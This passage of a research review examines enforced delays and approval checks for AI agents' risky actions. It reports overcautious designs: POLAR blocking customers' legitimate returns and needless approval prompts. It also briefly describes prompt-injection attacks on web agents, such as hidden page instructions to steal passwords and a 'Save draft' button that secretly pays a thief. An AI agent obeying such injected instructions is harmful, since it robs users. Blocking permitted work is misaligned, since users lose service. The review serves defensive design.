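Agents often take longer than 20 seconds even without an enforced delay, and developers can choose what users see or hear while they wait. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared silence with regular updates in an in-car assistant. The 45 participants, recruited from a car company, sat in a mock-up of a car and read out requests. One request, to find a route to work with a McDonald's on the way, took three steps and 26 seconds. The other, which involved finding a contact's address in an email and planning a charging stop, took six steps and 45 seconds.

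In the silent version, the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed a message that it was planning, and stayed silent until it began its final answer after 18 or 33 seconds. In the other version, it announced its plans and results every five seconds, for instance that it had found the contact or that the battery would run low. Both versions took the same time to finish. Each participant tried both, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

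People thought the assistant with updates was considerably faster. On a scale from 1 (very slow) to 7 (very fast), they rated it 5.19 for the 26-second task and 4.97 for the 45-second task, compared with 4.10 and 3.62 for the silent assistant. The longer task with updates seemed faster than the shorter one without them. Kirmayr and colleagues report an effect size of 1.01, meaning the average gain was about as large as the typical variation in the gain between people.

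The gain in trust was smaller, averaging about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (effect size 0.38). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.60, so the true gain could be close to zero. Frustration fell slightly. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the updates to take more effort to follow, but participants said small pieces of information were easier to take in than one long summary.

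Showing that the system is busy may not be enough to improve how people react to a wait. In the virtual reality experiment, a loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on how long the wait seemed, but a thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds seem shorter. At Intercom, a detailed display of what Fin was "thinking" slightly reduced positive feedback. The in-car updates may have worked better because they contained parts of the answer, which the driver could use or correct while waiting for the rest.

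During an enforced delay, an agent has less to report because the action is on hold. It can still name the action, as CowPilot does, explain why it is waiting and count down the time. This helps someone decide whether to object, but it is not the kind of progress report that made the in-car assistant seem faster.

### The labour illusion and the objection to using it

Intercom attributes the extra positive feedback to customers taking a slow reply for a careful one. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had described and named a similar effect on websites. In five experiments that simulated travel and dating sites, people could prefer a site that made them wait to one that returned the same results instantly, provided that the slower site showed signs of working for them.

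The chatbot in Tan and colleagues' experiment gave no such signs, but many participants still assumed it was working harder. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) describes an agent that adjusted its pauses to the conversation. People who discussed their careers with it interpreted its silences as effort and care. This increased their affective trust, which comes from feeling cared for, but not their cognitive trust, which concerns competence and accuracy.

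The illusion doesn't always improve people's opinion of a computer. Lavnikevich reviews research by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow algorithms more harshly than fast ones because they expected computers to be quick. The difference in how people judged humans and algorithms disappeared when the researchers directly varied the difficulty of the task. A pause may therefore help only when the task seems hard enough to need one.

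The ethical objection is that the pause misleads people about the quality of the answer. Users cannot check how long a model needed. If a developer adds nine seconds to make an answer seem considered, people may trust it more than they should, and Tan and colleagues expect this to affect novices more than experts. They cite a classification of manipulative designs by Shi and colleagues that calls the practice "performative deliberation". It can lead to other efforts to make a bot seem human. Intercom's follow-up ideas included replacing the word "thinking" with a typing indicator and removing unnecessary references to an "AI agent", to make Fin seem more human within legal and moral limits. One of those limits is a California law that forbids companies to use bots that mislead customers about being artificial in order to sell them something.

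A deliberate pause can help users without tricking them. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-framed delays helped people tell good advice from bad and rely less on the AI. They conclude that developers who use timing to influence users should explain it or let users control it. An enforced delay can easily meet that standard because it has a real purpose that developers can state in the interface.

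Disguising an enforced delay as thinking time would also undermine it. Suppose an agent holds a payment for 30 seconds so that the user can check the recipient. If the screen shows that the agent is "reviewing" the payment, the user may assume the agent has already checked it and not look. An honest message avoids this but gives the user no reason to think the agent worked harder, so an honest safety delay probably wouldn't get the higher ratings that hidden delays got in these experiments.

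### Waiting for an action that is ready to go

These AI experiments all measure how people react to waiting for an answer. The chatbot's server and Intercom's both added artificial delays, but users couldn't tell and could assume the system was still working. The in-car assistant likewise played scripted replies at fixed times. None of the experiments showed people a finished action, such as an email already written and addressed, and then made them wait 30 seconds for it to go out.

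People might mind waiting for an agent to send an email more than waiting for a chatbot to answer. They could not attribute the wait to careful thought, and they would know that they could send the email themselves with one click. But they could read the email while they waited, whereas people waiting for an answer have nothing to check yet. Only five of the 140 people who noticed the chatbot's delay said they had used the time well, for example by planning their next question.

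Kirmayr and colleagues' interviews suggest that people's reaction to waiting would depend on the action. Most participants wanted the assistant to check with them when a mistake would have serious consequences, and one said that "with emails, a lot can go wrong". Many were happy for it to choose a fast-food stop without asking. This favours delaying only risky actions over delaying every action, but participants were describing what they would like, not reacting to a delay they had experienced.

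A direct test would run for several weeks and give people the same 30-second wait both as a visible hold on a finished action and as ordinary processing time. It would also need to record how many people cancelled a wrong action, since even a delay that nobody minds is of little use if nobody checks anything during it. The results would apply only to people who stay and watch. Tan and colleagues suggest that when an agent works in the background for minutes or hours, the length of a delay may matter less than how well it fits in with what else the user is doing.

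## How long people will wait for delegated work

People who watch an agent work compare it with other software, which usually responds at once, while people who hand over a job and do something else compare it with whoever would otherwise have done the job. A 30-second hold on an email may annoy a user who is watching, but a user who would otherwise have waited until tomorrow for a colleague to send it will hardly notice.

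How much a delay matters depends on when the user needs the result. Suppose a user starts a three-hour job at 6 p.m. and comes back to it at 8 a.m. The agent has 11 hours to spare, so it could wait 30 seconds 1,320 times and still finish by 8 a.m. If the user needs the result at 9 p.m., a single wait makes it late.

### What companies accept from their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how long a response may take. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Of the 53 in this group who answered the question, 66 per cent allowed minutes or longer and 17 per cent had no limit. The question covered the whole response, so any enforced delay would count towards the limit.

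Pan and colleagues do not make clear whether the 66 per cent includes the 17 per cent. If it does, only about half the teams had set a limit of minutes or longer. An appendix describes the 17 per cent as having no defined limit "yet", so some of those teams may not have thought about it.

The interviews help explain this tolerance. Fifteen of the 20 teams ran agents that could work without a user waiting for the reply, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. One agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, and another helps software engineers sort through incidents. These tasks would otherwise distract staff from their main work. Interviewees estimated that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as a team member.

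By that estimate, the person would need at least 50 minutes. The agent could therefore wait another 45 minutes, or 90 delays of 30 seconds, before it became as slow as the person. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step is one action, a blanket delay of 30 seconds adds at most five minutes to each of those runs, so a five-minute job takes up to ten. Teams using such agents might accept a blanket delay and gain little from a selective one. But a blanket delay would make an agent that takes 200 actions in a row slower than the person.

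The other five teams needed replies in real time. Two of them built voice agents, and latency was their main difficulty. Callers expect a voice agent to reply as quickly as a person on the telephone, even if it finishes the paperwork sooner than a clerk would.

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence of how long people will wait. Pan and colleagues asked developers, not users. They recruited respondents through a Berkeley summit, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even a random sample of 53 answers would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around the 66 per cent. The tenfold advantage is an impression from the interviews, and only 39 per cent of survey respondents had explicitly compared their agent with existing software or human work.

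The survey concentrated on deployed systems, so it may also have missed agents that were abandoned earlier because they were too slow for their users. Pan and colleagues partly address this concern: they also asked how much of an obstacle latency was, and the answers were similar when they included experimental systems.

Even teams that tolerated slow agents often wanted them to be faster. Of 27 teams with deployed agents, 4 (about 15 per cent) called latency a critical problem, and 16 (59 per cent) said it was worse than they would like but good enough. Just over half of the deployed agents served a company's own employees, who usually can't switch to a competitor when a tool is slow.

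### Impatience in Claude Code

Programmers who use a coding agent interactively show more signs of impatience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. In 17 per cent of them, the user interrupted because the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive". The only more common reason, at 32 per cent, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information.

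Most turns end without interruption. Users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. If 17 per cent of interruptions in both groups happened because the agent seemed slow, stuck or excessive, those interruptions ended between one turn in 120 and one in 65.

Some of those interruptions had nothing to do with patience, because the category combines slow agents with agents that had frozen or did too much. Claude assigned the reasons from the session records, and because of privacy concerns, Anthropic could not check them by reading the conversations. The count also misses impatient users who stop watching and open another window without interrupting the agent.

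The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn usually ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, so its length mostly reflects the size of the task rather than how long programmers are willing to wait. But a delay is more noticeable when turns are short. One 30-second wait makes a 45-second turn two thirds longer, and four make it last 2 minutes 45 seconds.

A few users let the agent work for much longer. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. A 30-second wait adds only about 1 per cent to a 45-minute turn. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the arrival of many new users and a return from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

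Users may still be watching an agent during long turns. Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they monitor the agent and step in when necessary. Some of the people who delegate most may therefore still notice every delay.

### The price of speed

Prices also indicate how much people will pay to avoid waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge more for quick answers and less for slow ones. The table gives late November 2026 prices per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input prices vary in the same proportions.

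| Service | Speed or waiting time | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast | Faster than fast mode | \$120 | Not offered |
| Fast | Up to 2.5 times standard speed | \$80 | \$80 |
| Standard | Starts at once | \$40 | \$40 |
| Background, 2 hours | Within 2 hours | \$28 | Not offered |
| Background, 8 hours | Within 8 hours | \$24 | Not offered |
| Batch | OpenAI aims for 24 hours | \$20 | \$20 |

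Fast mode uses the same model as standard mode. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the model writes faster but doesn't start sooner. OpenAI's *Fast mode* recommends the service for user-facing applications and advises against it for large batch jobs.

Suppose a job costs \$2 at the standard rate and takes ten minutes, all of which the model spends writing. Fast mode raises the cost to \$4 and cuts the time to four minutes at best. The buyer pays an extra \$2 to save six minutes, or \$20 per hour saved. That is worthwhile for a programmer who would otherwise sit and wait, but not for one who is away at lunch. If half of the ten minutes were spent running tools, fast mode would save only three minutes, and the buyer would pay \$40 per hour saved.

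Enforced delays can cancel the benefit, because twelve 30-second waits use up the six minutes that the buyer paid to save. If a watching user's time is worth \$20 an hour, each wait also costs about 17 cents, so delaying all 100 actions of a job would cost nearly \$17, far more than the tokens.

The batch discount is weak evidence that people will wait long for an agent's work. Customers accept a wait of up to a day to save half the price, but that wait applies to each request to the model. An agent has to make its requests one after another, so a job with 100 consecutive requests could take 100 days if each took the full 24 hours. Anthropic does not offer the discount on its service for hosting agents. Customers who use batches are more likely to be sorting 10,000 documents, with one request for each, than running an agent.

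OpenAI's discounts for background requests are more relevant. According to OpenAI's *Background mode*, the company introduced the feature because agents such as Codex and its research tool can take several minutes to finish a task. Customers save 30 per cent if they can wait two hours and 40 per cent if they can wait eight. Most of the saving therefore comes from giving up an immediate answer, and waiting six more hours adds only 10 percentage points. This may reflect how customers value time, but it may equally reflect OpenAI's costs, since even a short window lets a provider move work away from busy periods.

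Customers may also care more about having results by the start of the next working day than about how many hours the work takes. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Need more completion_window options for batching, like 12h or multiple days*, a developer asked for a 25 per cent discount on work finished within 16 hours, so that AI could process one day's work before the next began. The developer also asked for a 75 per cent discount on work that could take many days.

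Faster models can change that calculation. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* describes researchers who start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning. OpenAI expects its Ultrafast service to let them complete several rounds in one working day. An extra hour of delay makes no difference to such a team overnight, but during the day it could mean one fewer round of experiments. People who get used to fast agents may also stop comparing them with human colleagues, so the patience that Pan and colleagues found in 2025 may not last.

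These prices show what some buyers will pay, but not how patient a typical user is, and the companies do not list how many customers choose each speed. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to patience. Mercer, in *Claude Opus 4.8 pricing*, reports that fast mode cost six times the standard rate for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but twice the rate for Opus 4.8, although Anthropic advertised the same speed-up of 2.5 times for Opus 4.6 as it does for today's models. The batch discount has been steadier. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Batch API*, describes the same 50 per cent discount for a wait of up to 24 hours.

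### Waits of a few minutes

Waits of a few minutes may be the most awkward, because they are too long to sit through and too short to get other work done. A handful of delays can turn a task that an agent would have finished in under a minute into one of these waits.

Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, writes that resuming an interrupted task takes time and leads to more errors. Nielsen refers to decades of human factors research but names no study and gives no figure. The effect must vary a great deal between tasks, since it is easier to go back to sorting an inbox than to a half-finished calculation.

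A simple model shows why this cost matters. Suppose a user can either watch the agent for the whole wait, $w$, or do something else and lose a fixed time, $s$, in switching there and back. The time lost is whichever is smaller:

$$\text{time lost} = \min(w, s)$$

Suppose a user loses three minutes by switching to another task. If the wait is one minute, the user does better to stay and loses only that minute. If the wait is half an hour, the user does better to switch, which loses three minutes but leaves the other 27 for other work. Extra delay therefore wastes the user's time only up to three minutes, and any delay beyond that does no further harm as long as nobody needs the result sooner.

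Four 30-second waits would stretch a 45-second turn to 2 minutes 45 seconds, nearly all of the three minutes. Another 20 waits would add ten minutes to the turn but only 15 seconds to the user's loss. A developer who wants to spare people's attention should therefore try hardest to avoid delays in jobs that would otherwise finish quickly, and can allow more delays in jobs that people already leave to run.

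The model assumes that users know in advance how long the wait will be. In practice, a user who expects a 20-second pause may watch for five minutes before giving up, and then also lose the time it takes to switch tasks. A user who leaves may come back long after the agent has finished. Showing users an estimate of the remaining time would help in both cases.

It also assumes that the user has to come back only once. A user who has to come back five times loses 15 minutes to switching. A 30-second delay that requires the user to come back and check each action can therefore take more than 30 seconds of the user's time. The clinicians and engineers in Pan and colleagues' interviews have other work to do, so being called back may bother them more than the wait itself.

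### Nielsen's advice for slow agents

Nielsen's article is mainly a set of design proposals for agents that run for hours or days. Nielsen bases them on long experience of interface design and personal use of AI tools, not on experiments with slow agents.

Nielsen wants the agent to ask any clarifying questions before a long run starts, then show a "run contract". This gives an estimated time range, a spending limit, what counts as finished and what the agent will not do. In one example, a marketing team asks for 1,500 versions of a newsletter in five languages. The contract estimates six to ten hours, limits spending to \$220 and forbids sending any drafts to customers. The team can shorten the job by asking for fewer versions.

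If the contract takes more than a second to appear, Nielsen assumes that the user may have turned to something else. The agent should then start without waiting for approval, because redoing a few steps wastes less time than standing idle. Only destructive actions that nobody can undo have to wait for approval. Nielsen bases this selective rule on the need to save users' time, and it uses an approval prompt instead of a delay.

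A progress bar works for waits of ten seconds to ten minutes, but not for a ten-hour job, where it moves only 5 per cent in half an hour. For long jobs, Nielsen prefers short reports of what the agent has concluded so far, which let the user notice if it has made a mistake. When the user returns, a summary should restate the original request, the decisions made since, and what will happen if the user does nothing. Nielsen describes returning to a finished research report after a day of other work and struggling to remember what it was for. A person asked to check a delayed action would need similar help, because the name of a file or a recipient means little to someone who has forgotten the job.

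Long waits can also make people less willing to stop an agent. Nielsen expects users who have waited 20 hours to accept poor work because they dread waiting another 20. If so, delays would weaken the safeguard they are meant to provide, at least when cancelling an action means starting again. Nielsen suggests showing users how much of the work they could keep. If 80 per cent is reusable, trying again takes four hours instead of 20.

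Absent users need an alert, but Nielsen's timings fit poorly with short delays. When an agent cannot continue without the user, Nielsen would send a phone notification at once, an email after 30 minutes and a text message after two hours. A 30-second delay would be over before most people had picked up the phone, while Railway's 48-hour grace period would leave time for all three messages.

If the user still doesn't answer, Nielsen suggests waiting perhaps four hours on a working day or 24 hours over a weekend, then taking the option with the least risk and cost. For a deletion, that would normally mean keeping the data, whereas under an enforced delay the deletion would go ahead when the delay ended. Users who are asleep or busy elsewhere mind a delay least, but they are also the least likely to use it to stop a mistake.

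## What makes an action risky enough to delay

A selective delay is meant for actions that are irreversible, costly or visible to outsiders. Emailing a signed contract to the wrong company is all three. But an action can have just one of these traits, so a rule that checks for only one of them will miss some risky actions.

### Three separate kinds of risk

An action is irreversible if the person or agent responsible cannot undo its effects. If an agent deletes the only copy of an old shopping list, the deletion is irreversible, even though the list was worth almost nothing and no outsider ever saw it.

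A costly action uses a lot of money, time or other resources. Suppose an agent starts a week-long calculation on a company's own servers by mistake. The company can stop the program and delete its files, which leaves every system as it was, but it cannot get the computing time back. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, treats time and tokens as sunk costs and leaves them out of its classification of reversibility. A rule based only on that classification would not delay the calculation.

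An externally visible action is one that outsiders can see or act on. If an agent puts the wrong opening hours on a shop's website at night and corrects them before anyone visits, the mistake has no lasting effect. But the agent could not know when the first visitor would arrive, which is a reason to treat visibility as a risk in itself, even when the action turns out to be reversible.

The three criteria miss some harmful actions. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study of actions in phone apps, describes someone who accidentally changed the difficulty setting in a language-learning app. The change was free, private and easy to reverse, but the person did not notice it at first, and it had a lasting effect on their learning. The study therefore also records how long an action's effects last and whether the user can check that it worked.

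### Five classes of reversibility

The table explains the five classes that Waghmare and Sufi use, with examples from their labels and rules.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back exactly what was there | Committing a change to code in Git, a version-control program | Act, then notify the user |
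| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without authorisation |

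These rules use approval prompts, but a developer could put a delay at the same points. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested shows an approval prompt from R2 upwards by default, so a selective delay with the same threshold would apply to every action in R2, R3 and R4.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
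2. The person or agent responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of past changes may meet only the first condition. The deletion of PocketOS's database did not meet the second, because the company needed its cloud provider to recover the data, so the deletion belongs in R3.

Developers can often make an action reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. A snapshot can't undo a sent email, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that have effects outside the system. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a snapshot can move an action into class R1 only if the software confirms before the call that it has saved the earlier state. If saving fails, the action keeps its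 original class.

The classes do not measure how much harm an action does. Waghmare and Sufi note that an R2 action can seriously affect people before anyone compensates for it, so developers still need separate limits on cost.

### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose an agent posts a message publicly and deletes it a minute later. People may already have read or copied it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it. *From Interaction to Impact*, by contrast, lists retracting a message within an app's two-minute limit as a form of reversibility. The stricter view makes more sense for deciding what to delay, because holding the message for a minute before posting gives the user as much time to notice a mistake as having a minute to delete it afterwards, and nobody can read it in the meantime.

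The word "intended" leaves out incidental effects. Moving a calendar event may automatically notify the guests, but Waghmare and Sufi classify such actions by whether the change itself can be undone. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every incidental notice would assign higher classes.

Restoring a file can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file followed by a colleague's edit, then tried to undo the agent's. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time, even though the file then matched the original. A rule that restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the mistake and kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs. When they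 were on the same line, it changed nothing. Databases had the same problem: deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. An action can therefore start in R1 or R2 and become harder to undo as other people build on it.

Recovery also depends on the software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. They tested Safari by a different procedure, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a single reversibility label for "close tab" cannot fit all these cases, although *Revisable by Design* holds that a task's tools determine how reversible the task is and that this is known before the agent starts.

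A refund compensates for a payment without restoring the earlier state. If an agent books a \$400 hotel room that the user can cancel for \$20, the booking fits R2 as long as the user accepts the fee. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a refund function is not enough, because the payment may have other consequences. If the booking left the account short and the user's rent payment failed, a refund a week later would not undo the missed rent payment.

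The same command for uploading code can fall into different classes depending on the destination. In a private repository, the agent can usually meet all three conditions, because the repository keeps earlier versions and outsiders can't see the change. In a public one, the third condition fails as soon as somebody copies the code. If the code contains a password, deleting the code does not make the password secret again. A rule therefore has to check the destination as well as the name of the tool. Even a private upload may be hard to undo if it triggers an automatic release to customers.

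Many small steps can add up to a large loss. Suppose an agent makes 200 bookings that each cost \$5 to cancel. Each fee is small and known, but cancelling all the bookings would cost \$1,000. A budget solves this problem better than classifying each action by its risk. With a limit of \$100 in possible cancellation fees, the agent could make 20 bookings freely and would have to wait before the 21st.

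Similarly, reading a private file and opening a web address may each be harmless alone but can leak information when an agent does one after the other. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore considers the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the software assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the call's destination is on an approved list. They also tried the software on recordings of earlier agent runs.

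### Developer labels and a model as judge

A developer still has to turn these definitions into a decision about each call. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It combines fixed labels with a language model's judgement to decide when to ask the user first. Its developers label every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks before uploading a file, which is labelled "always", but scrolls without asking because scrolling is labelled "never".

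Clicking a button is in the "maybe" group, because the button could open a menu or place an order. For actions in this group, a model reads the proposed action and the history so far and decides whether a person should approve it. The model is instructed to consider reversibility, safety, privacy and effects on other people, and to require approval when it is unsure.

This caution can interrupt users unnecessarily. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for tasks that included ordering a pizza, and six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart. That action is reversible, free and invisible to anyone else, so it meets none of the three criteria. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Two thought the number of approval prompts was about right, and two preferred having more than were strictly necessary.

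Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the system, such as web pages with hidden instructions to steal passwords or keys. None succeeded, but this does not measure the judge's accuracy, because in many cases the agent itself noticed something wrong and proposed a new plan, and in others it was running in an isolated environment with nothing to steal.

*From Interaction to Impact*, which inspired the judge's instructions, directly tested how well models make such judgements. The best model matched human labels of an action's impact (minimal, moderate or significant) 58 per cent of the time. The best score for reversibility was 67 per cent. The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions. One rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant, perhaps because it associated clearing with deletion. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would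 probably do better.

People disagree about these labels too, so better models would not solve the whole problem. The first two annotators chose the same label for reversibility in only 55.5 per cent of cases, but they agreed on the overall level of impact in 95 per cent. Part of the gap may be because reversibility had five options and impact had three. Deciding whether to delay an action takes only a yes or no, so asking about overall impact might give more consistent answers than using a fine scale of reversibility.

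### Detecting the step that commits a transaction

A web page can mislead a model that judges actions by what the page displays. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to a thief. The paper's system ignores the label and looks for a commit, the step that sends, pays, posts or deletes something.

The system counts a click or keypress as a commit if it activates a form's submit button, sends a form using the web's POST method (which passes data to a server to act on), or is a keyboard shortcut for sending, such as Ctrl+Enter. It then reads the actual recipient and amount from the form and compares them with the user's instruction. A commit is high-risk if it involves an outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned, or if the user only asked the agent to read something. The user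 must confirm every commit, but a routine one takes a single tap.

Irshad and colleagues tested this on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks with five open-weight models. The table gives the combined results.

| Check before a commit | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 per cent | 80 per cent | 0 |
| Confirmation that repeats the page's own label | 72 per cent | 77 per cent | 1.00 |
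| Verifiable Action Card | 0 per cent | 78 per cent | 0.94 |

The system never blocked a legitimate task. Some tasks failed for other reasons, but agents failed about as many without any check.

A program played the user and refused every commit that the system marked as high-risk, so the results show how well the rule separated these attacks from these tasks, but not whether real people would read the card. Every legitimate task involved a commit, so the burden of 0.94 confirmations means that the system asked for confirmation about once per commit. It doesn't show how often the system would interrupt a day of ordinary browsing.

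On other websites, the rule could flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. Many login pages use POST, so logging in would count as a commit even though it rarely does harm. A delete button that runs a script outside any form would probably not count, though clicking it could do a lot of harm.

In one of the attacks, the page showed the right payee while the user was deciding, then substituted another when the agent submitted the form. Irshad and colleagues' system checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser, and cancels the action if either has changed. A 30-second delay needs the same check because it gives a hostile page more time to make the swap.

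### Searching for an action that would undo this one

To test whether an action can be reversed, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) first has someone who knows the tools write down how to undo what each one does. Before the agent changes anything, the software searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, and gives each step a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1.

If another tool exactly reverses the action, the score is $w$, the author's confidence in that note. The score is also $w$ if the tool can reverse its own effect, as long as the necessary conditions hold. If undoing the action leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, the score falls in proportion to the loss $\ell$:

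$$\phi = w(1 - \ell)$$

An action scores zero if it uses something up permanently or reaches someone outside. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the action if that score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete sequence. With a confidence of 0.95, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855, so the action goes ahead. A loss of 0.2 gives 0.76, so the software blocks it.

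The score depends only on the weakest step, so it does not fall as small losses accumulate. If each of the 200 cancellations in the earlier example had a loss of 0.1, all of them would pass.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six fairly small models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Results were best for the airline, where four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1). At the retailer, scores fell for five of the six, including one that dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

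POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions. Nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so its error rate is unknown. At the retailer, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have asked for. In a separate test at the airline, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals. The airline's tools offered none, so the software refused nearly every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the search showed no advantage over refusing almost everything.

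These losses would probably be smaller if the same rule delayed actions instead of blocking them. When POLAR wrongly blocks a return, the whole task can fail, whereas a delay would hold the return for 30 seconds and then let it through.

The retail results also show that an action's reversibility doesn't indicate whether the user wants it. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests these questions separately, using 48 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ either in how serious a mistake would be or in whether the user asked for the action or only for something narrower. Three computer science students labelled these and other scenarios, 156 in total. A majority said the agent should act in 69, ask for approval in 71, request a missing fact in eight and refuse in one. The other seven had no majority. *DelegationBench* treats these labels as an informed reference point, not as the truth.

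A clear request makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule one out. When a customer asks to return an order, for example, the agent may enter the wrong order number. Comparing the details of an action with the user's words, as Irshad and colleagues do, could avoid delaying routine requests while holding actions that don't match.

### A registry of tools, and how unsettled its labels are

The simplest method at run time is to look the tool up in a list. Waghmare and Sufi's registry assigns a risk class to each of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Rules adjust the class according to a call's inputs, for example when a file edit is only a preview. Tools the software doesn't recognise go into class R4.

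The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. A delay that started at R2 would cover 172 tools, or about a third. The share of an agent's actions it delayed could be different, since agents use some tools far more often than others.

Waghmare and Sufi checked 738 combinations of rules and inputs, and the software gave the expected class every time. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the check shows that the software follows its rules, not that the rules are right. They drafted the registry with AI and still treat its labels as drafts.

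Developers of MCP tools can also attach hints to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could verify them. The resulting class differed from the one in the registry for 118 tools, or 24.5 per cent. It was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33.

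Nobody has established the correct class for each tool, so this is not an error rate. Some of the differences also come from the method. The hints cannot express compensation, so no tool could be classed as R2 from them. All 13 tools in the comparison that are listed as R2 in the registry therefore had to differ.

Many of the differences between the two sets of labels would not affect which tools are delayed. If delays started at R2, the labels would lead to different decisions for 61 of the 481 tools, or about 13 per cent. Using the hints would delay 41 of these tools, and using the registry would delay the other 20.

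A second comparison found more disagreement. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with an AI's help and rated 148 of them, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7 per cent), were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

This isn't an accuracy rate either. Sufi helped create the classes and approved the AI's suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, so the review was not independent. Some suggestions were wrong. For instance, the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option to write the results to a file. The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, where labels are hardest to settle. R1 makes up about a fifth of the sample but only 6 per cent of the registry.

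The disagreements in this review matter more for a delay because many of them fall at the threshold for delaying an action. The review and the registry would lead to different decisions for 38 of the 148 tools. Thirty of those are among the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable (R1), and only one of the 31 kept that label in the review. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the ratings differed partly over whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where the tool runs, so a company that wants to exempt these 31 tools from a delay would have to check them in its own systems.

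## How much protection a selective delay keeps

A selective delay protects less than a blanket one because some harm comes from actions outside the risky class, and because the system fails to recognise some risky actions and runs them at once. The remaining protection is easy to calculate if people check each held action equally carefully under both kinds of delay.

Suppose a company whose agents act without any delay can expect to lose an amount $L$, and that people cancel a harmful action with probability $c$ whenever a delay gives them the chance. A blanket delay always gives them the chance, so it prevents a loss of $cL$. A selective delay gives them the chance only if the action belongs to the risky class, which accounts for a share $s$ of the expected loss, and if the system recognises it, which happens for a share $r$ of that class. It therefore prevents a loss of $csrL$, and the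 share of protection it keeps is

$$\frac{csrL}{cL} = s \times r$$

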